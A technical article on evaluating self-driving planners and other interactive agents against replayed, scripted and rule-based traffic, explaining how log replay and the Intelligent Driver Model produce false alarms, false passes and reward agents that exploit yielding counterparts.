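# Testing interactive agents against counterparts that cannot respond to them

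## What it means for a counterpart to respond

Interactive agents are AI systems whose results depend on how others respond to them. Examples include a planner that drives a car among human drivers, a program that plays a game alongside a teammate, and an assistant that helps a customer with a refund. Developers do much of their testing with stand-ins for these counterparts. A stand-in may be a recording, a script, a simple formula or another trained model, and many behave the same way no matter what the agent does.

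Suppose a self-driving car is joining a motorway beside a lane of dense traffic, with perhaps a hundred metres of ramp left. The driver just behind it in the next lane can ease off and let it in, or close the gap and make it wait for the next gap. That choice depends partly on whether the car signals, how early it does so, and how far it has already edged over. What the car should do depends in turn on the driver. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats the on-ramp merge as a classic two-player game for this reason, since the car has little time and faces a driver who "may or may not yield". If a recording replaces the driver, the car still has to react to the driver's movements, but nothing the car does can change them.

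The *agent under test* is the system the tester wants to evaluate, here the planner of the merging car. A *counterpart* is any other driver, player, teammate or user that the agent meets in the test. A *policy* is a rule that takes what a party has seen and done so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one run from a starting situation to an end, after which the tester resets the scene. J(π, μ) is the agent's expected score over an episode when the agent follows policy π and the counterpart follows policy μ. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) sets up the same quantities for games in which each side sees only part of the situation, and its first example is human drivers around a self-driving car.

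Let hₜ be the shared history at step t, meaning all positions and actions up to that point, including the agent's latest action. A reactive counterpart draws its next action from μ(· | hₜ). A counterpart responds if and only if μ gives different probabilities for its next action after some pair of histories that differ only in the agent's past actions. A replayed counterpart is the simplest example of one that does not respond. Its actions b₁, b₂, …, b_T are all fixed before the agent's first move, so no choice of π can change them.

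The rules of Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge, a public contest in simulating traffic, require this separation. Entrants must supply one model for the self-driving car and another for everyone else. Each model receives the past behavior of both sides but not the other's next move, so that the traffic model could in principle be run with a new release of the driving software.

### Open and closed loops

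In an *open-loop* test, the planner proposes a trajectory and the tester measures how far it is from what the human driver did in the recording. The proposal doesn't move the car or change the recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the car goes where the planner sends it, and the planner's next input reflects where the car went.

A closed-loop test does not always include other drivers who react to the agent. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built the nuPlan benchmark from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. It scores planners on three separate challenges: open-loop, closed-loop with non-reactive traffic, and closed-loop with reactive traffic. In the second, the agent responds to traffic that does not respond to it. The terms also vary between papers. *MIXSIM*, by Suo, Wong and colleagues, uses "open-loop replay" for tests in which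 the traffic does not react and the car cannot carry out its own decisions, and describes this as the prevailing way to test self-driving vehicles in simulation.

Closed-loop replay gives the right answer only when the car repeats the recorded drive. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that the recorded traffic is then the best possible evidence of what the other cars would do. Once the car departs from the recorded drive, the other cars still react to where it was in the recording. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,636 scenarios in which a planner's drive departs from the recorded one, and replaying the original traffic around it produced a collision in 83.46% of them. They chose scenarios that put pressure on other cars, so the figure does not show how often replay would produce collisions in ordinary driving.

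The same logical fault appears outside driving, in the theory of online learning, where a player repeatedly chooses an action and an adversary sets the losses. The standard performance measure, regret, compares the player's losses with those of another sequence of actions. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that regret is calculated as if the adversary kept reacting to the original actions while the player took different ones. They call this a "peculiar situation" and note that it could never occur. It is also a fair description of log replay. Their alternative, *policy regret*, uses the losses the player would have incurred by following the other sequence from the start, with the adversary reacting to it.

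### From recordings to people

Counterparts differ in how much of the agent's behaviour can reach them. The table runs from least to most.

| Counterpart | What its next action can depend on | In the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The recording and the clock | The car behind slows, or doesn't, as it did on the day |
| Script with a trigger | A sequence written beforehand; the agent can affect when it starts | The car behind brakes once the agent passes a marked point |
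| Narrow rule | A few quantities, such as speed and the gap ahead | The car behind brakes for anything in front of it |
| Learned traffic model | The recent scene, weighed as recorded driving suggests | The car behind slows or closes up as drivers in the data tended to |
| Frozen policy | The episode so far, in pursuit of a goal of its own | A trained driver contests the gap, in the same way every day |
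| Learning opponent | The episode and the agent's conduct in earlier ones | The driver finds out that this car backs off |
| Person | All of these, and what the person believes about the agent | The driver wonders whether the car has seen them |

Testers usually use scripts when they want the same critical moment every time. ASAM's *Introduction* to OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format for driving scenarios, gives predictable and highly precise scenarios as the format's primary use and leaves models of driver behaviour outside its scope. An event in such a file starts when a trigger becomes true. According to ASAM's *Conditions and triggers*, a trigger's conditions may refer to the time, the state of one vehicle or the relation between two. GeoScenario's *Scenario Orchestration* describes a typical case in which a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk when the tested car reaches a chosen spot,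 which guarantees the distance between them. The agent driving the car therefore influences only when the pedestrian sets off. If it brakes early to let the pedestrian cross, the pedestrian still walks the same path at the same pace. A designer can chain many triggers until the script starts to resemble a rule, but it will still contain only the branches that the designer thought of.

The best-known narrow rule in driving is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Karnchanachari and colleagues use it for the reactive vehicles in nuPlan, which keep to the centre line of their lane and can only speed up or slow down. Even in the reactive challenge, pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded movements, because the benchmark's designers judged that they often behave uncooperatively and are therefore hard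 to model. The road users least likely to cooperate with the agent therefore cannot react to it.

According to *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025), replayed vehicles follow realistic recorded paths but do not interact, while rule-based vehicles are easy to interpret and control but all drive much alike. Learned models are meant to fix both problems, but they are not yet the norm. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) finds that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move other vehicles by simple rules or recorded trajectories.

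Every counterpart above the learning opponent in the table is *frozen* in the broad sense that it may react within an episode but carries nothing over to the next. In Arora's notation, a learning opponent in episode k plays μₖ = R(πₖ₋ₘ₊₁, …, πₖ), where R is a fixed reaction rule and m is the number of the agent's recent policies that the opponent takes into account. For a frozen counterpart, R returns the same μ whatever policies the agent has used. If the agent keeps one policy π for m episodes in a row, the opponent settles on a stable response to it, which Arora writes R∞(π). The agent's long-run score is then J(π, R∞(π)), its score against that response.

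People come last because they can do all of this and also reason about the agent. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), for example, studies two human drivers who meet in the same merge, each free to respond to the other.

A test with more responsive counterparts is not always better. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model among reactive vehicles but tests it among replayed ones, because errors in the simulation of reactive traffic would affect the model's score. Replay is also reproducible. These are good reasons to use replay when testing how well a system predicts its own path, but not when testing whether other drivers would let it in.

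### The merge in numbers

Suppose the agent gains 3 points if it goes and the other driver yields, loses 10 if both go, and gets 0 if it waits. If the other driver yields with probability p, going is worth

3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10,

which is above zero only when p exceeds 10/13, or about 0.77. The payoffs are invented. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) has a similar game at its core, with one driver deciding whether to change lanes and the other whether to yield or block, but leaves the payoffs as parameters to estimate.

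A tester has a set of recorded merges, and in 80% of them the driver behind yielded. The agent can either signal clearly and merge early or cut in late. The tester runs both manoeuvres against the recordings, assuming that each reaches the same gap. The recorded car slows in 80% of the runs either way, because it cannot respond to the agent. Both manoeuvres therefore score 13 × 0.8 − 10 = 0.4, which beats waiting, and the tester has no reason to prefer one to the other.

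If real drivers yield to the early merge 90% of the time and to the late cut-in 40% of the time, the true scores are 1.7 and −4.8, respectively.

The recordings themselves may be sound. If four in five of the recorded drivers merged early and the rest cut in late, the overall share of yielding is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and 0.4 is the correct average score for that mixture. The mistake is assigning that average to each manoeuvre separately. More recordings of the same kind would not help, since they would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

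The 90% and the 40% are invented too, but some evidence supports the direction of the difference. *Influence of surrounding traffic on lane change dynamics* (Jokhio, Dürr et al., 2024) describes the turn signal as a request that the driver behind accepts or rejects. It cites an earlier simulator study in which the drivers behind preferred an early signal and were willing to cooperate when they got one.

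A third policy signals early, watches whether the gap opens, and goes only if it does. In this simplified game it never collides, so it scores 3p, which is 2.4 against the recordings and 2.7 on the road. Replay tests this policy tolerably well, because the policy has to read the other car's movement, and recorded movement is as easy to read as live movement. But replay leaves out the effect of the agent's signal on the other driver.

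In real traffic, the share of drivers who yield can fall below the 0.77 threshold. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, extracted 1,077 merges from overhead footage of a congested site in China. They classed 789 (about 73%) as courteous, because the neighbouring driver gave way, and 288 as rude, because that driver competed for the space and got past. With the payoffs above, an agent that always went ahead at that rate would lose roughly half a point per merge on average. The merging drivers in the study did not always go ahead. When the neighbour was rude, they slowed, let that car pass and moved in behind it, travelling an average of 27.5 metres during the merge, compared with 18.4 when the neighbour was courteous. The 73% therefore reflects how neighbours responded to people who merged in this watchful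 way, and an agent that merges differently should expect a different rate.

### What a test can hide

*Assumed deference* is planning as if others will give way when they may not. If an agent assumes that drivers at every merge will give way 80% of the time, as they did in the recordings, it will cut in late whenever that saves a second or two. It expects a value of 0.4 from a manoeuvre that is worth −4.8. Replay cannot correct this expectation, because replay rests on the same assumption.

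An agent can also be right that others will yield and still drive badly. *Exploitation of yielding* is scoring well by leaving others to avoid the conflict. Against a counterpart that always brakes, p is 1 for any manoeuvre, so even the most aggressive cut-in earns the full 3 points. The others have to brake hard, but a J that counts only the agent's own result omits this. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes traditional rule-based traffic models, including IDM, as "overly accommodating", which is the condition that rewards such behaviour.

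Too much caution can cause a *standoff*, in which each side waits for the other and neither proceeds. Waiting scores 0 in the example whatever the other driver does, so the score doesn't distinguish a merge that never happens from a sensible pause. Replay also tends to prevent standoffs, because the recorded car drives off on schedule and the agent can take the space behind it. Two polite drivers, or two copies of the same cautious planner, have no such schedule and can keep waiting for each other.

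*Failure to adapt* means acting the same way even when the counterpart turns out to be of a different kind. In a city where drivers yield to the early merge only 60% of the time, the merge's value drops from 1.7 to −2.2, so the agent should wait. Over equal time in the two cities, an agent that always merges early averages −0.25, while one that recognises which city it is in and waits in the second averages 0.85. A test in the first city alone would give both agents the same score.

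The last failure takes time to appear. An agent is open to *being taken advantage of* when counterparts can learn that it gives way and then stop giving way themselves. The watchful policy, the best of those above, is the one with this weakness. Commuters who meet the car every morning may notice that it backs off whenever they close the gap. If the share who yield falls from 90% to 10%, the policy's score falls from 2.7 to 0.3, and the car is usually left waiting at the end of the ramp. Against a frozen counterpart, it would keep scoring 2.7 however long the test ran.

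Arora and colleagues prove that the loss a player suffers from an adversary's reactions can grow without limit and not show up in standard regret. Their adversary looks only at the player's first move. If that move was one particular action, the adversary imposes the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the player does. The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, although a player who had opened with a different action and stuck to it would have lost nothing. Standard regret is still zero because it holds the adversary's reactions fixed.

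## Replayed traffic and the errors it adds and hides

Log replay starts from a scene that a sensor-equipped car recorded on the road. The recording includes a map and the position, heading and speed of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian the car detected. The simulator places these road users where they were in the first frame, and the planner under test takes control of the recording car. In nuPlan, the benchmark of Karnchanachari and colleagues, the planner receives the current scene and returns a path. A controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and a simplified model of the car's motion gives its next position. Every other road user moves to its recorded position for that moment. This cycle normally repeats ten times a second for 15 seconds.

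The other drivers in the recording could see and react to the car that recorded them. In nuPlan, a human drove that car because Karnchanachari and colleagues did not want planners to imitate automated driving. Suppose the human signalled at second 3 of the scene and the driver behind eased off at second 4. In the notation above, easing off was a draw from μ(· | hₜ), where the history hₜ included the human's signal. If the planner never signals, the driver behind still eases off in replay, though they might hardly ever have done so without the signal.

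The human's path depends on the other drivers in the same way. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) sent a car along the recorded human path in nuPlan. Its collision score fell from 98.8 out of 100 among the recorded vehicles to 85.6 among reactive ones.

### False alarms

A recorded car can hit the planner's car from behind just because the planner drives slightly slower than the human did. Suppose the human drove at 15 metres per second, the planner drives at 14, and a recorded car 12 metres behind drives at 15. The gap shrinks by a metre every second, so the recorded car hits the planner's car after 12 seconds. A real driver would have slowed down long before then. These numbers are invented, but a nuPlan run is long enough for this crash to happen.

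*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) compared replay with traffic that can respond. The researchers, at the ride-hailing company Lyft, trained a neural network, also called SimNet, on 1,000 hours of recorded driving to move the vehicles around a self-driving car. When they put a stationary car in front of a moving one, the replayed cars hit it in every scene, while SimNet's cars avoided it in 97%. They then ran one planner, trained to imitate human drivers, in both kinds of traffic. It had 60 rear collisions under replay and two with SimNet.

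Not all of the 60 were false alarms. In some scenes the planner was only a little slower than the human had been. In others it failed to set off at a green light, and the recorded car behind drove into it. A real driver would probably have stopped in either case, but failing to move at a green light is still a fault.

It is less clear how much of the trouble in replay comes from such collisions. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), the paper that first proposed the benchmark, attributes the "vast majority of interventions" in closed-loop simulation to traffic that does not react, such as vehicles that drive into the tested car. As evidence, it cites *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which tested a planner among replayed traffic for 25 seconds at a time.

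Houston and colleagues report that the limitations of replay "dominate the total errors", but they left those errors out of their results and give no figure for them. The errors also include cases in which the car strayed so far from its recorded position that its perception stopped working, which a more responsive driver behind it would not fix. The SimNet experiment partly supports the stronger claim, since 60 of the planner's 66 collisions under replay were rear collisions. But this result covers only one planner, and the planner itself caused some of the 60.

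### Deciding who is at fault

Benchmarks deal with false alarms by counting only the collisions that the tested car caused. In nuPlan, an at-fault collision can reduce the score for the whole scene to zero. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark that follows nuPlan's approach, sets out the cases:

| Collision | Is the tested car at fault? |
|---|---|
| The tested car is stationary (below 0.1 m/s) | No |
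| The other road user is stationary | Yes |
| The tested car drives into someone ahead | Yes |
| Someone drives into the tested car from behind | Only if it is changing lanes |
| The two touch side to side | Only if the tested car is changing lanes |

A car counts as changing lanes if it overlaps at least two lanes and is also drifting sideways by more than 0.3 metres.

Other benchmarks assign fault differently. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests whether planners react to sudden hazards, counts any sideways contact between a moving car and a pedestrian or cyclist as the car's fault, as well as any case where the car reverses into someone. One of its two datasets has no map, so sideways contact with another vehicle never counts as the car's fault there. The CARLA simulator, by contrast, counts rear-end collisions as the agent's fault. Jaeger and colleagues list rear-end collisions in scenes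 where another car runs a red light as one of their planner's two main failures in CARLA.

Fault rules remove some real faults along with the false alarms. If a planner sits at a green light and a replayed car hits it from behind, the collision doesn't count because the planner was stationary. Only a separate measure of progress, such as the one in nuPlan, can reveal the problem.

The late cut-in from the merge example is harder to catch. If the recorded driver did not yield, the replayed car may run into the planner's car. The planner is at fault if it is still crossing the line when this happens, but if it is already fully in the lane, it is hit from behind and the collision does not count. On the road, the driver behind would have had to brake hard and might not have stopped in time.

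*OnCue* (2026), which generates dangerous driving scenes, also tests planners on 148 encounters from ordinary recordings. In 109 of these, the other vehicle is following the tested car. As a finer check, it runs the encounters once with plain replay and again with followers that can brake. A follower brakes when the tested car is ahead on its path and pointing in roughly the same direction, and otherwise keeps to the recording. Its view of the car is delayed by either 0.1 or 1.0 seconds. A collision that disappears with both delays was probably a false alarm. If the cars still collide with the shorter delay, the planner probably left too little room. If they collide only with the longer delay, avoiding the collision depended on the follower reacting quickly.

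### False passes

False passes are harder to notice than false alarms, because a false alarm leaves a collision for the tester to investigate, while a false pass looks like any other success. The late cut-in in the merge example was a false pass, since the recorded car slowed as it had for the human. Replay also preserves gaps that a human negotiated, and *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* warns that an agent among replayed vehicles may learn to wait passively for "a guaranteed merge gap" instead of negotiating for space.

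In the SimNet experiment, replay ended standoffs that might otherwise have lasted. The planner wrongly stayed still 32 times under replay and 124 times in SimNet's traffic. Bergamini and colleagues expected some increase, because a scene that ended in a rear collision under replay could end in SimNet with the planner and the car behind it both stopped. But the increase of 92 was larger than the total number of rear collisions.

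The planner would not set off at an intersection while the cars around it stood still. This is *causal confusion*, in which a model that learns by imitation mistakes something that accompanies the right action for the reason for it. In human driving, neighbouring cars often start to move when it is right to go, and the planner relied on their movement as its cue. Replay hid this error because the recorded cars moved off on schedule, whereas in SimNet's traffic the cue sometimes never came.

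The figure of 124 may overstate how often the planner would get stuck on a real street. SimNet also learned by imitation, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that it has the same fault, so some of the standoffs may have happened because neither model would start before the other. A human driver behind would probably have honked. Still, the planner did depend on its neighbours to move first, and replaying more scenes would not have exposed this.

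### Testing four seconds at a time

Both kinds of error tend to grow during a run, as the tested car drifts away from the human's path. A short run limits the drift. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) shortens the test to four seconds. The planner receives real camera images and laser scans from one recorded moment and returns a trajectory. The car follows this trajectory with no further input from the planner, while everyone else repeats the recording. In the example of the slow planner, the gap behind the car would shrink from 12 metres to 8, without a crash.

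The main reason for this design was that realistic new camera images are hard to produce. A planner that works from camera images needs new ones as soon as the car leaves its recorded path, but a planner that takes in images only once can use the original ones.

NAVSIM's score for a scene is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 1 if there is no at-fault collision, 0.5 if the car hits a static object such as a traffic cone and is at fault, and 0 otherwise. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves. The other terms, each between 0 and 1, measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C).

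To check NAVSIM's score, Dauner and colleagues ran 151 planners through both NAVSIM and nuPlan's 15-second closed-loop simulation. NAVSIM's score tracked the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. But the other vehicles in the 15-second runs were also replayed by default, and switching to rule-based reactive traffic had little effect on how closely NAVSIM's score tracked the results. The comparison therefore supports NAVSIM as a substitute for nuPlan that needs less computation, but it is much weaker evidence of how a planner would perform among people.

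The fault rules also affect which planners do well. In *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues count three kinds of collision as at fault: those with anything stationary, those at the front of the car, and those at its side when it is in an intersection or in more than one lane. They do not count collisions in which a moving vehicle hits the car from behind, and they suspect that this makes the rear view less important. A car about to merge needs to know what is behind it, but a planner with only a wide front view scored 83.8 out of 100, close to the 84.0 scored by each of the two best planners, one with a laser scanner and the other with cameras all round.

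Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, turned NAVSIM into a test with two stages of four seconds each. The first stage works as before, except that IDM now moves the other vehicles, so they can brake for the tested car. For the second stage, the researchers rendered artificial camera images in advance from an average of 12 positions around the place that the human driver had reached after four seconds. The planner produces a new trajectory from each position. If x̂ is where the car ended the first stage and xᵢ is one of the new starting positions, the weight of that position is

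wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores. A planner that drifts off course in the first four seconds therefore has to show that it can recover from roughly where it ended up.

This method needs about 13 decisions from the planner per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second run in nuPlan. Across 83 planners, its scores accounted for 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% when only a single stage was used. Cao and colleagues do not claim that it predicts performance on real roads. Their reactive vehicles keep to lane centre lines, as nuPlan's do.

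Neither version leaves much time for an interaction to develop. In NAVSIM the planner cannot follow the watchful policy from the merge example, because it has to commit to all four seconds before anyone could have responded. Pseudo-simulation shows it one more scene, but the researchers prepared that scene before any planner ran. The car's recent motion in that scene comes from a similar human drive, so a planner that forced its way in and one that waited for a gap could begin the second stage in the same situation, if they ended the first in about the same place. If a driver had to brake hard for the planner in the first stage, the second stage does not reflect that. Standoffs are also hard to detect, since a car that stands still for four seconds may be sensibly cautious.

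### Why testers keep using replay

Replay gives the same test every time, so Dauner and colleagues get identical scores whenever they rerun a deterministic planner. This makes it easier to compare the 463 entries that 143 teams submitted to their 2024 competition.

Replay also avoids the errors a traffic model can add. SimNet's vehicles were on average 2.99 metres from their true positions after five seconds, even though the self-driving car followed its recorded path exactly. When a model moves the other cars, either the planner or the model may have caused a collision, and the tester has to work out which.

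*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation*, published in March 2026, uses replay in its tests to avoid this problem. It compares a model that learned only from recordings with one that also practised in simulation among both replayed and reactive vehicles. When the models updated their paths once a second, practice cut the collision rate from 2.74% to 2.00%. Both models met the same recorded traffic, so errors in simulated drivers cannot explain the difference. Their average distance from the human's path was also the same, so the second model did not simply stay closer to it. But the test cannot show whether practice ended the habit of waiting for a guaranteed gap, because the gap is still guaranteed in replayed traffic.

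The study also found that replayed vehicles can be useful in training. Models trained only among reactive vehicles had fewer collisions in the first second of a run than those trained only among replayed ones, but more in the last two seconds. The paper's hypothesis is that the reactive vehicles became passive as a run went on, while the replayed ones stayed assertive. An even mixture of reactive and replayed vehicles gave the lowest collision rate at four of the six update intervals tested.

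Replay works best when only the tested car needs to respond. *ReactBench-AD* inserts a hazard into the car's path and checks whether the planner avoids it. One of its scores counts only at-fault collisions with the inserted object. If the tested car brakes in time and a replayed car then hits it from behind, that score does not change.

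## Rule-based traffic that always gives way

The simplest way to stop replayed cars from driving into whatever is in their path is to let them brake. Karnchanachari and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model for nuPlan's reactive vehicles partly because it reduces false collisions and lets scenes run longer, although the formula was not designed for this purpose. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) used it to study congestion and kept it as simple as they could. It describes a driver following one other car in a single lane, whereas a merge involves two lanes and requires drivers to settle who goes first.

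### The formula

IDM sets a car's acceleration as

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants to reach, s the gap to the car ahead, and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The constants are the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking rate b, the minimum gap s₀, the headway T in seconds, and an exponent δ, usually 4.

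The first two terms in the square brackets describe driving on an empty road. The car's acceleration is *a* at standstill and falls as the car nears its desired speed v₀. With δ = 4, the car still has 94% of its full acceleration at half the desired speed.

The last term handles braking by comparing the actual gap with a desired gap, s\*. If the two are equal, the term roughly cancels the car's tendency to accelerate. If the actual gap is half the desired one, the term is four times as large. The desired gap is the sum of the minimum gap, the distance the car covers in T seconds, and an extra distance that grows with the closing speed. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, a guide to an online traffic simulation, sets T at 1.5 seconds and s₀ at 2 metres for cars. It gives realistic headways as 2 seconds down to 0.8 or less.

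The extra distance is the "intelligent" part. If a car approaches a stationary obstacle, so that Δv = v, and we ignore the other two parts of s\*, the braking term simplifies to (v²/2s)²/b. The quantity v²/2s is the constant braking that would stop the car exactly at the obstacle. If that equals b, the car brakes at b. If it is twice b, the car brakes at four times b, which is more than it needs and soon brings the situation back under control. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) explains that the model is collision-free because it brakes harder than is comfortable when necessary.

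### One cut-in

Now suppose that the agent under test cuts in. The follower is driving at its desired speed of 15 m/s, and the agent enters its lane 12 metres ahead at 10 m/s. Let s₀ be 2 metres, T 1.5 seconds, a 1 m/s² and b 3 m/s². The desired gap is

s\* = 2 + 15 × 1.5 + (15 × 5) / (2√3) = 2 + 22.5 + 21.7 ≈ 46.2 metres.

The follower is already at its desired speed, so the empty-road terms cancel and its acceleration is −(46.2/12)², or about −14.8 m/s². That is one and a half times the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

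The follower can avoid a crash with far less braking than this. It has to lose 5 m/s within 12 metres, which takes constant braking of 5²/(2 × 12), or about 1 m/s². A driver who took a second to react would need about 1.8 m/s².

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, describe the same overreaction. In their example, a car merges 10 metres ahead of another while both travel at 80 km/h, so the gap is short but not closing. IDM still brakes at 8 m/s², the physical maximum the researchers assume. They attribute this to the formula's worst-case assumption that the car in front could make an emergency stop at any moment. Human drivers normally trust the car in front not to do this.

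Their revised formula also estimates the braking needed if the car in front keeps its current acceleration, and uses this to moderate IDM's response. In their example, braking stays within 2 m/s². In the cut-in above, the formula would produce braking of about 4.1 m/s² instead of 14.8.

Simulators often limit the braking instead. SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* gives passenger cars a normal braking limit of 4.5 m/s², which IDM may exceed, and a hard limit of 9 m/s². Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* sets the limit at 6 m/s² in highway-env, a small open-source driving simulator. Each of these limits is several times the braking the follower needs, so the cut-in ends without a collision. With a limit of 8 m/s², the follower would brake at the limit for about a quarter of a second and then ease off. When the two cars reached the same speed, they would be about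 10 metres apart, and the follower would still be braking at about 2 m/s² to widen the gap.

A tester who counts only collisions therefore records the merge as successful. Counting hard braking by other cars would expose the cut-in, but it would also penalise harmless merges like the one at 80 km/h. Cars controlled by IDM brake harder than real drivers would, and they always brake when another car cuts in.

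### What the follower notices

The formula has no input for a turn signal or for a car alongside that is drifting towards the line. The follower does not react to the agent until the agent counts as the car in front.

Simulators differ in which vehicle a rule-based car responds to. In highway-env, a car follows the vehicle ahead in its own lane, and also checks the new lane when it is changing lanes itself. In Waymo's simulator Waymax, according to the *waymax.agents* documentation, each Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) car keeps to its recorded path and treats the first object a short way along it as the car in front. An agent might then make the car behind brake just by putting a corner of its vehicle over the lane line.

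The follower always brakes when the gap to the car in front is too short. Different settings change how hard it brakes, but none of them stop it from braking. The guide to the online simulation describes pushy drivers as having a short headway and high values of a and b. With a headway of 0.8 seconds, an a of 2.5 m/s² and the other values as before, the formula would still give the follower in the cut-in a deceleration of about 13.3 m/s². With the revised formula of Kesting and colleagues, the follower brakes more gently but just as reliably.

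Testing against this traffic ranks the two policies from the merge example in the wrong order. An IDM follower cannot detect the watchful policy's early signal, so it does not open a gap, and the policy scores close to 0 in dense traffic. The late cut-in succeeds every time, although it did far worse than the watchful policy under the yielding rates assumed earlier for real drivers.

The simulated cars can be subject to limits that don't apply to the agent. In highway-env, an IDM car won't change lanes if that would make the car behind brake at more than 2 m/s². The agent's cut-in described above requires more than seven times that braking. The follower's rule doesn't penalize the agent for this, so any penalty has to come from the tester's score.

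### Learning among cars that yield

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a small experiment that suggests what an agent learns from such traffic. The simulator starts from nine-second recorded scenes and uses the first second as background. The researchers trained one group of agents among replayed cars and another among IDM cars, then tested both groups in both kinds of traffic.

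They used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward for each action the agent could take. The agent normally picks the action with the highest estimate, here a combination of acceleration and steering. The reward at each step was

rₜ = −1[collision] − 1[off the road],

where each bracketed term counts as 1 if the event is happening and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 30 million steps, and the results are averages over three training runs. They show the share of scenes in which the agent touched anything, whoever was at fault:

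| Training traffic | Tested among replayed cars | Tested among IDM cars |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed cars | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| IDM cars | 25.15% | 6.50% |

The agents trained among IDM cars collided 3.9 times as often when the traffic stopped yielding, although the paper reports a more than fourfold increase. Testing them only in IDM traffic would have revealed little of this weakness. The paper's main comparison of planners used only IDM traffic, and the agents' collision rate of 6.50% fell between 4.59% for the best imitation-trained planner and 10.68% for a planner adapted from Wayformer, a model that predicts how traffic will move.

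Fu and colleagues believe the agents came to "overfit or exploit" the easier traffic. IDM cars stop for the agent, so it has less reason to learn to avoid collisions itself. A DQN learns that an action is bad only if a penalty tends to follow it. Suppose, to simplify, that a cut-in among replayed cars ends in a collision one time in five. The cut-in is then worth about −0.2, compared with 0 for waiting, so the agent learns to wait. Among IDM cars, the car behind brakes every time, so both actions are worth 0 and training gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

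With this reward, neglect is the more likely fault, because the agent gains nothing by forcing its way in. That changes if the reward includes progress, as driving rewards often do. If getting into the lane earns 0.1, the cut-in is worth −0.1 among the replayed cars and +0.1 among the IDM cars. Training in IDM traffic would then teach the agent to exploit yielding by making others brake.

One such reward comes from *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025), a training framework built on Waymax. It gives the agent 0.2 for each step on which the car advances along its route. *V-Max* used this reward among replayed cars, which never yield to the agent. In IDM traffic, the same term would reward the agent for every gap it forced open.

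### How much of the 25% is real

Some of the collisions under replay must be false alarms. The replay-trained agents faced the same recorded cars and collided in only 8.67% of scenes, but they had practised among those cars for 30 million steps. Their reward penalised every collision, including those from behind, which gave them a strong incentive to learn to stay out of the way of cars that never brake. The IDM-trained agents had no such practice.

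They also travelled less far under replay, averaging 163% of the human's distance along the route, compared with 194% for the replay-trained agents. (Both figures exceed 100% because an agent can drive past the point where the human's recording ends.) A slower car is more likely to be hit from behind.

Charraut and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much such practice matters. They tested several planners among replayed cars and counted all collisions and, separately, those that were the planner's fault under nuPlan's rules. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

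| Planner | Practised among replayed cars | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Share not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | Yes | 7.81% | 5.57% | 29% |
| Imitation combined with SAC | Yes | 2.16% | 1.46% | 32% |
| SAC (reinforcement learning) | Yes | 1.74% | 1.17% | 33% |
| IDM used as a planner | No | 7.50% | 3.25% | 57% |
| Imitation only | No | 13.14% | 4.49% | 66% |
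| PDM (rule-based) | No | 4.70% | 1.11% | 76% |

The planners trained among replayed cars were not at fault in about a third of their collisions, compared with 57% to 76% for the other planners. If the same shares held in the 2023 experiment, the replay-trained agents would have caused collisions in about 6% of scenes and the IDM-trained agents in 6% to 11%. The IDM-trained agents' rate would then be at most nearly double that of the replay-trained agents, a much smaller difference than the raw figures suggest.

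This estimate is crude because it applies shares from one set of planners to quite different agents. It may also favor the IDM-trained agents, because nuPlan's rules do not count a collision as an agent's fault if it is hit from behind after completing a cut-in. An agent that has learned to rely on others braking could well have many such collisions.

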